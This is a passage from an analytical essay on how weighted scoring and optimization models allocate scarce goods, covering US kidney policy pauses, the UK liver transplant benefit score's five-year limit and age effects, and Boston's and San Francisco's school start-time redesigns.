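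The committee may have been right on both counts. Its members had seen the simulations and had drawn on several rounds of public comment as well as the survey. Still, seven of its ten objectives are at least partly about maintaining existing access or priority, and the constraints use existing inequalities between races and regions as the limit. That gives the old rules a lot of influence, though survey participants were never asked whether those inequalities were an acceptable limit.

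The new method was better, but the switch left out the survey participants. A second survey could have asked them about results, such as how many transplants for hard-to-match patients they would give up to shorten the typical journey by 50 miles. The simulator could have supplied realistic numbers for that question. The planners of the 2022 exercise had no such numbers.

### The Board redirects the project

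On 5 September 2023 the OPTN's board gave the kidney and pancreas committees new goals, which were to reduce the number of donated organs that go unused, reduce allocation out of sequence, and consider a faster route for organs that are hard to place, according to an OPTN (2025) presentation. *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), from AOPO, the trade association of organ procurement organizations, counts 9,266 kidneys that were recovered in 2024 but never transplanted, and reports a rise of 83 per cent in five years.

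None of the eight patient types in the survey related to unused kidneys. Waste is a result of the whole system, so it can't be scored for individual patients or included in pairwise questions about them. The outcome-based method could include waste once the simulator could predict it.

In early 2024 the committee asked the transplant registry whether it could simulate kidneys going unused, and in November the registry reported that it could. By June 2025 the MIT team had found many policies among its 50,000 that might leave fewer kidneys unused than the current rules did in simulation. The registry's model still did not cover allocation out of sequence, which the board also aimed to address.

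At the committee's meeting that month, the chair complained mildly of stops, starts and redirects, and asked whether the work was now going in the right direction. HRSA's representative replied that too much emphasis on utility causes problems for other parts of good policy, and blamed a misreading of the federal rule against wasting organs. The committee had spent nearly two years on a goal set by the board, and HRSA, which oversees the board, now had some doubts about that goal.

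### HRSA pauses the work

Two weeks later, on 1 July 2025, HRSA paused all new policy work on composite scores. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the OPTN should first deal with allocation out of sequence, so that future rules would rest on reliable data. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes for 28 July, a disappointed kidney committee member argued that the OPTN could do both at once, and thought the new score would itself relieve many of the problems.

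In August, HRSA told the OPTN's patient affairs committee that compliance with the kidney rules had fallen from 95 per cent to between 75 and 80 per cent after an earlier reform replaced local areas with 250-mile circles. The share of unused organs had risen over the same years, so HRSA saw no evidence that staff had to skip patients to avoid wasting organs (OPTN minutes, 2025).

The first figure is a serious problem for the simulations, because a model that assumes staff follow the ranking will mislead if they depart from it for a fifth or more of kidneys. But the fall happened under the old type of rule, with classes and circles, so it is little evidence of whether a points total would do better or worse. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because if teams recovered more hard-to-place kidneys, both waste and skipping would rise, even if skipping saved some kidneys. HRSA told the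 committee that its comparison of compliance before and after policy changes was not definitive evidence of cause.

Patients' representatives disagreed among themselves. One relayed fears that people would miss a match because of the pause. The chair and another member said the composite score was unpopular in their regions because people there expected to receive fewer organs. A third supported dealing with compliance first, since nobody could judge a policy that staff so often ignored.

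HRSA also cited the OPTN's shrinking financial reserves, and it gave no restart date. In an August memo, the agency said it expected work to resume as these constraints eased (HRSA, 2025). The kidney committee turned to smaller projects, such as educating patients and removing an outdated screening tool. The committee's proposal for placing hard-to-use kidneys faster went to a board workgroup after HRSA asked for revisions (OPTN, 2025, minutes for 24 November).

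The project still appears to be on hold in late 2026. In August the OPTN (2026) told members that its surplus was exhausted and that the fee for registering a patient would rise from $1,036 to $1,268. The board must now budget for the whole cost of a policy, from development to monitoring, in the year it approves the policy. A new kidney score would be a large item for one year's budget, and the OPTN planned to put nothing into reserves for the year that began in October.

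### Different organs, different values

The pause also leaves in place a set of rules that value patients very differently depending on which organ has failed. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, reviewed 127 articles on the US systems and found no common ethical standard. Together with the changes to the lung score, the picture is roughly this:

| Organ | Who has priority |
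|---|---|
| Liver | Patients most likely to die soon without a transplant, even if others would live longer after one |
| Kidney | Mostly those who have waited longest or are hard to match, with the best kidneys steered to patients expected to live longest |
| Lung | A points total in which urgency and survival after transplant have equal weight |
| Heart | Six tiers, set largely by the treatment a patient is receiving |

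Some of this variety has a medical reason. The National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies* points out that dialysis gives kidney patients time that liver patients don't have, and that federal rules allow for such differences. An 80-year-old and a 30-year-old with equal need for a liver should perhaps rank equally, even if they would not for a kidney that could last decades. But medical differences can't explain all of it, because the kidney rules also conflict with each other.

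For a kidney patient without diabetes, the score that estimates survival adds 0.047 for each year of age over 25 and 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1). Higher scores mean shorter expected survival. Going from one year of dialysis to nine adds 0.315 × ln(10/2), or 0.51, the same as being almost 11 years older. The eight extra years give the patient more priority for waiting, but they can also move the patient out of the group that is offered the best kidneys first.

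The formulas also treat fairness inconsistently. The current liver score adds 1.33 points for women, partly because a blood test in the older version made women look healthier than they were. The kidney index formerly rated kidneys from Black donors as riskier, with no established biological reason. Removing race barely changed how well the index predicted failure (a standard measure of accuracy went from 0.640 to 0.639), and the OPTN has since dropped race from the index. Dale and colleagues want risk scores to predict only risk, with fairness handled elsewhere in the system. A composite score makes that easier because sex, age or access can each have a separate weight that anyone can see and dispute.

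When a patient's priority depends on doctors' choices, the rules can change those choices. After the six-tier heart system began in 2018, hospitals used short-term heart pumps, which move a patient up the list, more often and the longer-term devices that had lost priority less often. Deaths on the waiting list fell, but in early comparisons that Dale and colleagues cite, estimated six-month survival after a transplant also fell, from 93.4 to 77.9 per cent. Longer journeys, older patients and the greater use of pumps may all have contributed to that fall.

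## UK donor livers: a score that looks five years ahead

Since March 2018, the UK's liver score has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a single prediction of how much longer each would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. The score has no percentages for a committee to negotiate, but it counts only the first five years, and that limit acts as a weight. A patients' group objected to the limit three years before the score came into use.

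### Two predictions and a subtraction

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates donor organs in the UK, used to offer most livers to the local transplant centre first. Doctors there usually chose the sickest suitable patient, as measured by the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which is based on a few blood tests. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, a computer instead picks a named patient from the whole country.

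NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, explains the method. Statisticians built one model to predict survival on the waiting list and another to predict survival after a transplant. Together the models use 21 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood results, and seven about the donor. Each model produces a curve showing the patient's chance of still being alive at every point in the next five years. The area under the curve is the time that the patient can expect to live within those five years, so

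Transplant Benefit Score = expected time alive with this liver − expected time alive without a transplant

with both times cut off at five years. Someone expected to live 4.5 of the next five years with the liver and 2 without it would score 2.5 years, or about 913 days. NHSBT's own examples, which appear to be in days, include 690 for a patient with a bile duct disease and 764 for one with liver cancer.

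The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the score more simply, as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. That would be a cruder measure. Without a transplant, a patient who would die next week and one who would die in four years both have no chance of being alive in five, but the area under the curve is almost zero for the first and four years for the second.

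Many donor livers are allocated without the score. Children and people with sudden liver failure have priority, and transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. UK hospitals carried out 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Only 2,389 donor livers went to patients selected using the score, not counting the months in 2020 when named offers were suspended because of COVID-19.

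### Who chose benefit, and over what

The Liver Advisory Group of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) began looking at a national scheme in 2009. Delegates at a 2012 conference favoured ranking patients by benefit but wanted more work done, and in November 2013 the advisory group set up a working unit. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the unit's brief was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. The brief did not mention long waits or the quality of patients' lives.

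The unit simulated four rules on 1,287 patients who registered in 2013 and 629 donors:

| Rule | Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | Patient chosen by the centre | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | Patient with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | Patient with the longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
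| Benefit | Patient with the largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit gave the best results, but only narrowly. It gained 681 years of survival over the existing scheme, compared with 606 for ranking by need. The extra 75 years amount to three weeks per patient, and ranking by benefit prevented no more deaths than ranking by need. Total survival averages about four years per patient, so NHSBT seems to have counted survival only within the same five-year limit as the score. If so, the test can't show how many years of survival are lost by using that limit in the score, because the results also leave out any years beyond it.

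The unit recommended benefit in November 2014, and NHSBT then asked stakeholders, including patients' groups, to comment. Walmsley (2015), in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, replied for PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC). Doctors often diagnose this bile duct disease in early adulthood and cannot cure it without a transplant. Walmsley agreed with benefit in principle, but warned that the five-year cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". NHSBT's simulations had predicted that fewer young people, cancer patients and PSC patients would get a liver within a year of joining the list. Walmsley asked NHSBT to assess the effect on the young specifically and to schedule at least three chances to modify the scheme in its first five years.

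The advisory group approved the scheme in principle in May 2015. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, each transplant centre has one vote, as does a representative for children, but patients have none. Stakeholders could comment on a recommendation, whereas members of the US lung and kidney committees had at least seen patients' survey answers before settling on a design.

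### How the limit changes the order

Take a 30-year-old who would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old who would live 1 year without and 12 with. These invented lifespans are certain, to keep the arithmetic simple. The ranking depends on how many years the score counts:

| Years counted | 30-year-old's score | 65-year-old's score | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
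| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 65-year-old |
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 65-year-old |
| 14 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Tie |
| 20 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 35 − 3 = 32 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30-year-old |

If both patients would outlive the limit after a transplant, the score counts the same number of years with a new liver for each. The 65-year-old leads by two years because that patient would die two years sooner without a transplant. Doubling the limit to ten years would make no difference to this pair.

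The score is therefore a weighted sum of years of life, with a weight of 1 for each of the first five years and 0 for every later year. Nobody listed these numbers as weights, and a committee that saw them in a table might have questioned the sudden drop. A gradual decline, even a steep one, would favour the younger patient. If each year counted for 10 per cent less than the year before, the 30-year-old would score 7.0 and the 65-year-old 6.2.

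Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones. The choice is statistically reasonable, since forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead would be much less reliable, and the British Liver Trust notes that doctors already find it hard to predict survival after a transplant.

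Removing the limit would also create a problem that critics of the score seldom discuss. A score that counts whole lifetimes can pass over someone who is about to die in favour of someone who could safely wait. In the example, the 30-year-old would still rank first, by 15 points to 11, even if able to live 20 years without a transplant, while the 65-year-old would die within a year. The five-year limit prevents this, though apparently nobody chose it for that reason.

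The limit also makes survival after a transplant, which is one half of the formula, nearly irrelevant. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups, whatever their age, can expect around 4.5 of those five years. Suppose that figure varies from 4.3 to 4.7 years between patients, while survival without a transplant varies from 0.5 to 4. The formula gives both halves the same weight, but survival after a transplant can change a score by only 0.4 years, while survival without one can change it by 3.5. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although NHSBT had introduced it to take account of benefit as well. Their conclusion is supported by the simulation results, in which need alone did almost as well.

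The US lung score also counts survival only up to five years after a transplant, but it weights urgency and survival separately and adds points for patients under 18. The UK's designers couldn't compensate younger adults in this way because the liver score is a single measure without separate weights.

### Cancer that appeared to lengthen life

Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, March 2023) that the score's model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival on the list means a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant, so patients with cancer were rarely selected by the score during the scheme's first three years.

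NHSBT built separate waiting-list models for patients with and without cancer, using 660 registrations for the first and 3,859 for the second. Neither model contained a coefficient for the effect of cancer. The effect appeared only when the computer ranked the predictions from both models on one list, so an expert could have checked every coefficient and missed it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

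US records from 2010 to 2019 suggest the opposite. After a correction for bias in waiting-list data, patients with liver cancer survived for less time on average without a transplant than other candidates did. Except among the very sickest, they also gained more years from a transplant than other patients with equally poor liver function.

Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Their argument could justify a lower predicted benefit after surgery, but it does not explain why a patient with cancer should be expected to survive longer without surgery than an otherwise identical patient without cancer.

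NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) had noticed part of the problem earlier. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, its 2020 paper for the advisory group, recorded the monitoring committee's concern about the number of offers to liver cancer patients. The models dated from 2014 and were due for an update anyway. In 2021, NHSBT told the group that the update had produced "unexpected results".

The investigation identified a technical setting, the single registration period assumed for everyone now waiting. The statisticians have to assume one because survival on the list depends partly on the year when a patient registered. The original score used the earliest year in the data, and the advisory group agreed to use the latest period, 2013 to 2016. NHSBT put the new estimates into use on 4 October 2022, more than four years after the launch. In May 2023 it also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient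 to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the effect was statistically significant.

The revision came five months before the *Lancet* article, so Attia and colleagues did not prompt it. In April 2025, patients' groups still did not know whether the revision had worked, and asked NHSBT for an update.

### Younger patients

The revision left the five-year limit in place. Under the old scheme, before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 already waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* (2023), which drew on a BBC investigation. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports a gap of 156 days in 2023, almost four times as large.

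The *Financial Times* investigated the subject in November 2023, as Narayanan and colleagues recount. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out by accident that an algorithm would determine her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how strongly it favoured older patients from a web calculator built by a team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who also co-wrote the *Lancet* critique.

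Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that for anyone under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible" to score high enough for priority. A modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) supports a weaker claim. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes the study's main finding. The score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list than for many younger patients with very urgent disease (UKELD scores above 60).

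The best argument for the score's treatment of age is that death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups after 2018, as livers shifted from younger to older patients. Older people tend to die sooner than younger people with similar blood results, so a ranking that ignores age exposes them to more risk while they wait. Whether the change was fair depends on what a scheme should equalize. People who want every patient to have the same chance of surviving the wait can call it an improvement, but those who think a death at 30 is a greater loss than a death at 65 will object. Their objection rests on the years of life beyond the five-year limit, which the score does not count.

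Trivedi also reported that patients found the bias unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, whereas older patients more often had disease linked to drinking. This argument is about who deserves a liver, so extending the limit would not address it. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. They think automation has led to a focus on maximizing years of life partly because years are easier to calculate than what people deserve. They also think the public should debate this choice openly.

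### Deaths on the waiting list

NHSBT replied to the BBC that difficult decisions were unavoidable and that the system was saving lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years without reducing survival after transplants.

The longer record is less impressive. The NHS Blood and Transplant monitoring report of October 2025 compares patients by the year in which they registered:

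| Died or became too ill for a transplant | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

In the simulation, the score had cut these outcomes from 7 to 4 per cent, and NHSBT told hospitals to expect 45 fewer deaths a year. In practice, the results for at least one year's patients were no better than before. The pandemic disrupted transplants and the supply of livers changed from year to year, so the worst figure does not show that the score failed. The early fall may also have had another cause, because national sharing began on the same day as the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing, along with a better measure of need, accounts for the lives saved. A fairer test would compare the score with a national scheme based on need alone, and in NHSBT's simulation the two led to the same number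 of deaths.

### Quality of life and the 2025 review

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme and surveyed patients, families and professionals. In their April 2025 response, the seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people had died while waiting, but asked NHSBT to count more than five years of survival, review the weighting of age and have independent experts check the algorithm. They also wanted the score to include quality of life. One former patient described three years on the list as "existing" rather than living, and others reported suicidal thoughts.

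The score does not account for this, since a patient who is miserable but unlikely to die soon gains few years from a transplant. NHSBT made a partial exception for "variant syndromes", a group of conditions that justify a transplant without an immediate danger of death. These patients wait in a separate queue, ordered by waiting time. For each suitable liver, the computer picks one of the queues at random, with fixed odds based on the share of new patients who have these conditions. The variant queue's share was 3 per cent at launch and has averaged 10 per cent overall. But as Walmsley had objected in 2015, patients with mild liver failure and an equally poor quality of life stay in the main queue, where their suffering does not raise their score.

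Quality of life could also affect a ranking in two opposite ways. The patient organisations want patients whose quality of life is poor on the waiting list to get higher priority. Health economists usually multiply the years gained by their expected quality, which can lower the priority of disabled people, as Narayanan and colleagues warn. A committee that agreed to "include quality of life" would still have to choose between these two approaches.

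PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from 29 September 2025, sets out the main recommendations in the review's draft report:

- Base the score on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Stop using age as an "unadjusted variable".
- Bring cancer and variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- Introduce an appeals process immediately.
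- Provide a calculator so that people can see how the score ranks patients.

Survival after a transplant had little effect on the old score, so moving to need would be a smaller change than it sounds. Changing the role of age could matter more. If a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same blood results got the same score, younger patients would move up, but more older patients would probably die waiting, as they did before 2018. The phrase "unadjusted variable" doesn't make clear how far the new score would go. The charity PSC Support welcomed the proposals but wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system had been shown to be fair. Doctors had used those livers to help PSC patients who were left waiting under the existing score. The charity was also concerned that NHSBT had failed to carry out some agreed changes for more than five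 years.

The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* critique, had also helped update the score's estimates, according to the membership list in a paper from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). The same bulletin reported that NHSBT had recruited patient partners for all its organ advisory groups, which now need them present for a quorum. The allocation policy in force since 3 October 2025 still used transplant benefit, so the five-year limit remained while the redesign began.

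## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Boston's school district used an optimization model to choose start times in 2017 and published the result for every school, whereas a patient passed over by the UK's liver score may never find out. Protests ended the Boston plan in just over two weeks. San Francisco changed its start times in 2021 with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's plan, and the new times stayed in force.

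### Why start times affect the cost of buses

Suppose two schools have two morning bus routes each. If both schools start at the same time, all four routes run at once and need four buses. If one school starts 45 minutes before the other, each bus can finish a route for the first school, then run one for the second, so two buses are enough. Banerjee and Smilowitz (2018), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, use this example to introduce the general rule that a district needs as many buses as the largest number of routes it runs at once, counting the drive between routes as part of a route.

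Districts therefore spread start times across the morning, so changing one school's start time can affect others. If a high school moves from 7:30 to 8:30, its bus routes run at the same time as those of the schools that already start at 8:30. The district then has to pay for more buses or move another school to 7:30.

In 1990 Boston divided its schools among start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and ruled that the groups would swap every five years. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that nobody enforced the rule and most schools kept their 1990 times. By 2017 about 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's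 $1 billion budget. Because staff drew up the bus routes by hand, they could hardly work out what a different set of start times would cost.

### What the Boston model counted

The district held a competition to find a better method. A team from MIT won, made up of professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

One possible objective was to give parents and staff the start times they wanted. The district had asked them to rate every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The analysis rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0, then averaged them for each school. The district decided to give a parent's ratings twice the weight of a staff member's.

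Putting everyone on the same scale, like averaging people's weights, ignores how much each person has at stake. A parent who would lose a job over an early start counts the same as one who would hardly mind.

Every school's parent score included three imaginary parents whose views matched the district average. At a school where only three real parents answered, the district average therefore made up half the score. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, so this adjustment diluted the views of parents at those schools the most.

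The district eventually gave up on maximizing the score. The MIT team had traced the efficient frontier between satisfaction and the number of buses, and found that one more percentage point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses. Parents at the same school also disagreed. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the district's governing board, describes a large elementary school where every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

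People seemed to agree more on general aims, and the district settled on four, to be pursued fairly across groups:

- Have more high school students start after 8:00.
- Have fewer elementary students finish after 4:00 in the afternoon.
- Give priority to schools with many special education students.
- Save money on transport and spend it in classrooms.

The model minimizes a weighted sum of objectives like these. For most of them, the modeller only has to specify how bad each possible start time is for each school. For example, a high school that starts before 8:00 could add a penalty for each of its students.

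Transport is harder because it depends on pairs of schools. If a bus can finish one trip and reach the start of another with g minutes to spare, the pair of trips adds

−(1 − g/T)

as long as g is below a limit T. Other pairs add nothing. With a limit of 30 minutes, a bus that goes straight on to its next trip adds −1, and one that waits 15 minutes adds −0.5. The model adds up these figures for all pairs of trips, along with a term that spreads start times across the morning. To search for good times, the computer picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

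The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district and found that Boston could reduce early high school starts and late elementary finishes at the same time, at little or no cost. That cost did not include the disruption to families' schedules. The team had looked at an objective that penalized any change from a school's current time, but limiting change was not one of the four aims. The threshold in the first aim was also a choice, since a high school starting at 8:05 would meet it in full but still start 25 minutes earlier than the pediatricians recommended.

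### The vote, the protests and the withdrawal

The district said it had engaged about 20,000 people by 15 November 2017, a figure that included more than 10,000 website views. Of the remaining 10,500 or so, about 8,500 had answered the survey and 1,660 had filled in an online form. The district had met only about 400 people in person, most of them at 17 community events.

On 6 December the School Committee, the district's governing board, voted unanimously that future start times should serve the agreed aims. The district announced each school's new times the next day, according to an opinion article in the Bay State Banner, a Boston newspaper.

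About 85 per cent of schools would have new start times, and some would move by two hours or more. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Much of this change came from giving elementary schools the early slots. Karp, the father of a three-year-old with complex medical needs, writes in the article *BPS Parent* that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would rise from 6 to 29. Some pupils at these schools had been starting at 9:30.

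An online petition had more than 5,300 signatures by 11 December, according to *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*, a 2017 post by adamg on a local news site. It later passed 8,000. At the School Committee meeting on 13 December, parents carried signs such as "Families over algorithms" and about 80 people testified against the plan, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* in The Regulatory Review. Five city councillors asked for a delay, and the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan. The district withdrew it on 22 December. The failure later played a part in the superintendent's resignation, according to Scharfenberg's 2018 Boston Globe report, *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*.

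### Which savings were real

Boston did use the MIT team's bus routes, and accounts of the project sometimes run the two schemes together. The published abstract of the study, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, reports the School Committee's unanimous approval of new start times but not their withdrawal. The figures for buses separate the parts:

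| Routes | Start times | Buses | Did Boston use this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | Existing | 650 | Until summer 2017 |
| Computed, with a cautious first-year cut | Existing | About 600 | From autumn 2017 |
| Computed, with the full cut | Existing | 530 | Not in the first year |
| Computed, with the full cut | Chosen to save buses | 450 | No |

Taking 50 buses off the road saved almost $5 million a year, and the average student's ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district and MIT team's account of the project, estimates that the start-time plan would have saved another $12 million a year. Bertsimas and colleagues mention up to $18 million for classrooms, a figure that may include some of the routing savings.

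The routes changed how buses reached schools without changing when each family's day began. The district could also phase them in. A new start time takes effect all at once, and moving only some schools can create the route conflicts that the model was meant to avoid.

### Four explanations for the failure

Many parents complained that the district had consulted them about aims but then announced start times they didn't expect. The School Committee approved the aims only a day before families saw what these meant for their own schools, which supports the complaint. According to the Bay State Banner, most parents at the meetings wanted high schools to start later, but nobody asked them whether elementary schools should start earlier in exchange. Karp says the council of special education parents learned of the new policy only two days before the announcement. The district's calendar lists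 a meeting with that council on 13 November, so the district had probably discussed the subject with the council, but not the specific times.

The consultation was partly concrete, since the survey asked parents to rate every start time, including 7:15, for their own children. They mostly preferred times between 8:00 and 8:30. The survey didn't ask about trade-offs, such as how much earlier parents would let a young child start so that teenagers could sleep longer. Asking might only have made the protests start sooner, because parents at the same school disagreed about every time on the list.

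Another explanation is that losses were easier to see than gains. Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, argues that the benefits sounded vague beside the personal effects of a new timetable. Spread evenly over Boston's 125 public schools, $12 million a year is about $96,000 each, which few parents would notice, whereas they would notice at once if their child's school day ended at 1:30. Goodman reports that about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, up from 39 per cent of white students and lower shares of other groups. Many families therefore stood to gain the most popular start times, but few of them publicly defended the plan. Ito suspects that the winners paid less attention, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. The losses were also less concentrated than this explanation implies, because most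 schools would have had to change their start times.

Some of the researchers' defenders saw the protesters as privileged families protecting an advantage. White students did have an advantage. Route Fifty, a news site about local government, reports that 10 per cent of them started before 8:00, compared with 30 per cent of black students. Ito had co-signed an article against the plan, but he reconsidered because the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where about 15 per cent of students were white.

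A photograph of one protest is weak evidence about the thousands who signed the petition, though, and this account does not easily explain the civil rights groups' opposition. They argued that poorer families have less flexibility at work and would struggle most with new times. The model treated a 7:15 start the same for a parent who can work from home and a parent who works a fixed shift. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not establish whether richer and poorer households wanted different times for their young children, because too few people replied at some schools. Giving each racial group an equal share of popular times is therefore a weaker guarantee of fairness than it sounds.

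The remaining charge is that officials hid their choices behind an algorithm. The Bay State Banner article called the algorithm "soul-less" and said that nobody affected had a say in the data it used. Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts blamed the officials who had set its goals. Martin similarly told Education Week (2019) that "the algorithm is not able to make a political decision."

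The district presented its aims publicly three weeks before the vote, but parents could not see how the weights turned those aims into a 7:15 start, or try other weights. A public version was feasible, since the Globe published a simulation in 2018 that let readers trade cost, parents' preferences and student health against one another. According to Ito, the team could also have added constraints to prevent extreme results such as the 1:30 finishes. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that an algorithm lets leaders rely on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". Boston's consultation had found some agreement on the aims, which does not establish agreement on how much each should count.

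The evidence is strongest for the complaint about consultation and for the size of the losses. The account by the district and the MIT team attributes the failure to how much start times changed, with a median change of one hour. The size of the changes resulted from the objective function.

### Making disruption an objective

Banerjee and Smilowitz worked with an unnamed district that wanted to save buses without upsetting families. They measure the disruption at a school as the number of minutes between its old and new start times. One version of their model minimizes

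buses + φ × largest change at any school

If φ is 0.1 per minute, the model will add a bus if doing so cuts the largest change by more than ten minutes. Another version fixes the number of buses and then minimizes disruption.

Which plan is least disruptive depends on how the changes at different schools are combined. Suppose one plan moves a single school by 60 minutes and another moves three schools by 25 minutes each. The first plan is better if the goal is to minimize the total change (60 minutes against 75), but the second is better if the goal is to minimize the largest change (25 minutes against 60), an approach known as *minimax*. Because minimax takes into account only the worst-off school, Banerjee and Smilowitz also try a stricter version that minimizes the largest change, then the second largest, and so on.

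They tested these rules on ten imaginary districts based on the real one, each with 15 schools and 59 morning routes. In the cases where schools already started at three different times, the results were:

| After using as few buses as possible, the model minimizes | Average change (minutes) | Spread between schools (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 29.7 | 22.5 |
| The largest change | 22.6 | 18.3 |
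| The largest change, then the second largest, and so on | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| The total change | 16.9 | 18.7 |

Every row uses the same number of buses. Many schedules tie for the fewest buses, and a model that minimizes only buses chooses among them without considering how much start times change. Using disruption only to break ties cut the average change by 43 per cent. Boston's model had other objectives and might have had fewer ties, but the result suggests that some disruption may be avoidable without giving up any savings.

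Beyond that point, reducing disruption requires more buses. Banerjee and Smilowitz call the increase the *price of fairness*. If the cheapest schedule needs 24 buses and a schedule that moves no school by more than 15 minutes needs 30, the price is 6/24, or 25 per cent. The price depends heavily on a district's current start times. When all the imaginary schools began at 8:45, moving them by up to 15 minutes saved more than $750,000 a year. When they all began at 9:20, the latest time allowed, a 15-minute limit saved nothing, because schools could only move earlier. The real district's start times were already spread out, and the researchers found no schedule that was fair enough and also saved $500,000, the least the district would accept to make a change.

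An objective that penalizes changes to start times treats the current times as the ones people are entitled to. In Boston, that would have helped the schools that had held popular times since 1990, and Goodman concedes that more stability there would have meant less equity. Banerjee and Smilowitz share out the changes fairly, but this doesn't necessarily share out good start times fairly, and a school that has always started at 7:15 may prefer a large change. Their model lets a district give any school a negative penalty for a change that helps it, though someone still has to decide which schools would benefit. The US kidney committee faced a similar choice when it used existing inequalities as the limit for its new score.

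### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In 2019 California passed a law requiring middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. San Francisco had until July 2022 to comply. In December 2020, while schools were teaching online, the district's chief of operations contacted Delarue. He and Martin worked on the new times with Zhen Lian, a researcher now at Yale.

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) sets out the method, called interactive optimization. Lian describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Officials know what a schedule has to achieve but need researchers, who don't know the district, to compute one. Officials often realize that a requirement is missing only when they see a schedule that breaks it. If they have to send each new requirement back to the researchers, both sides spend much of their time waiting.

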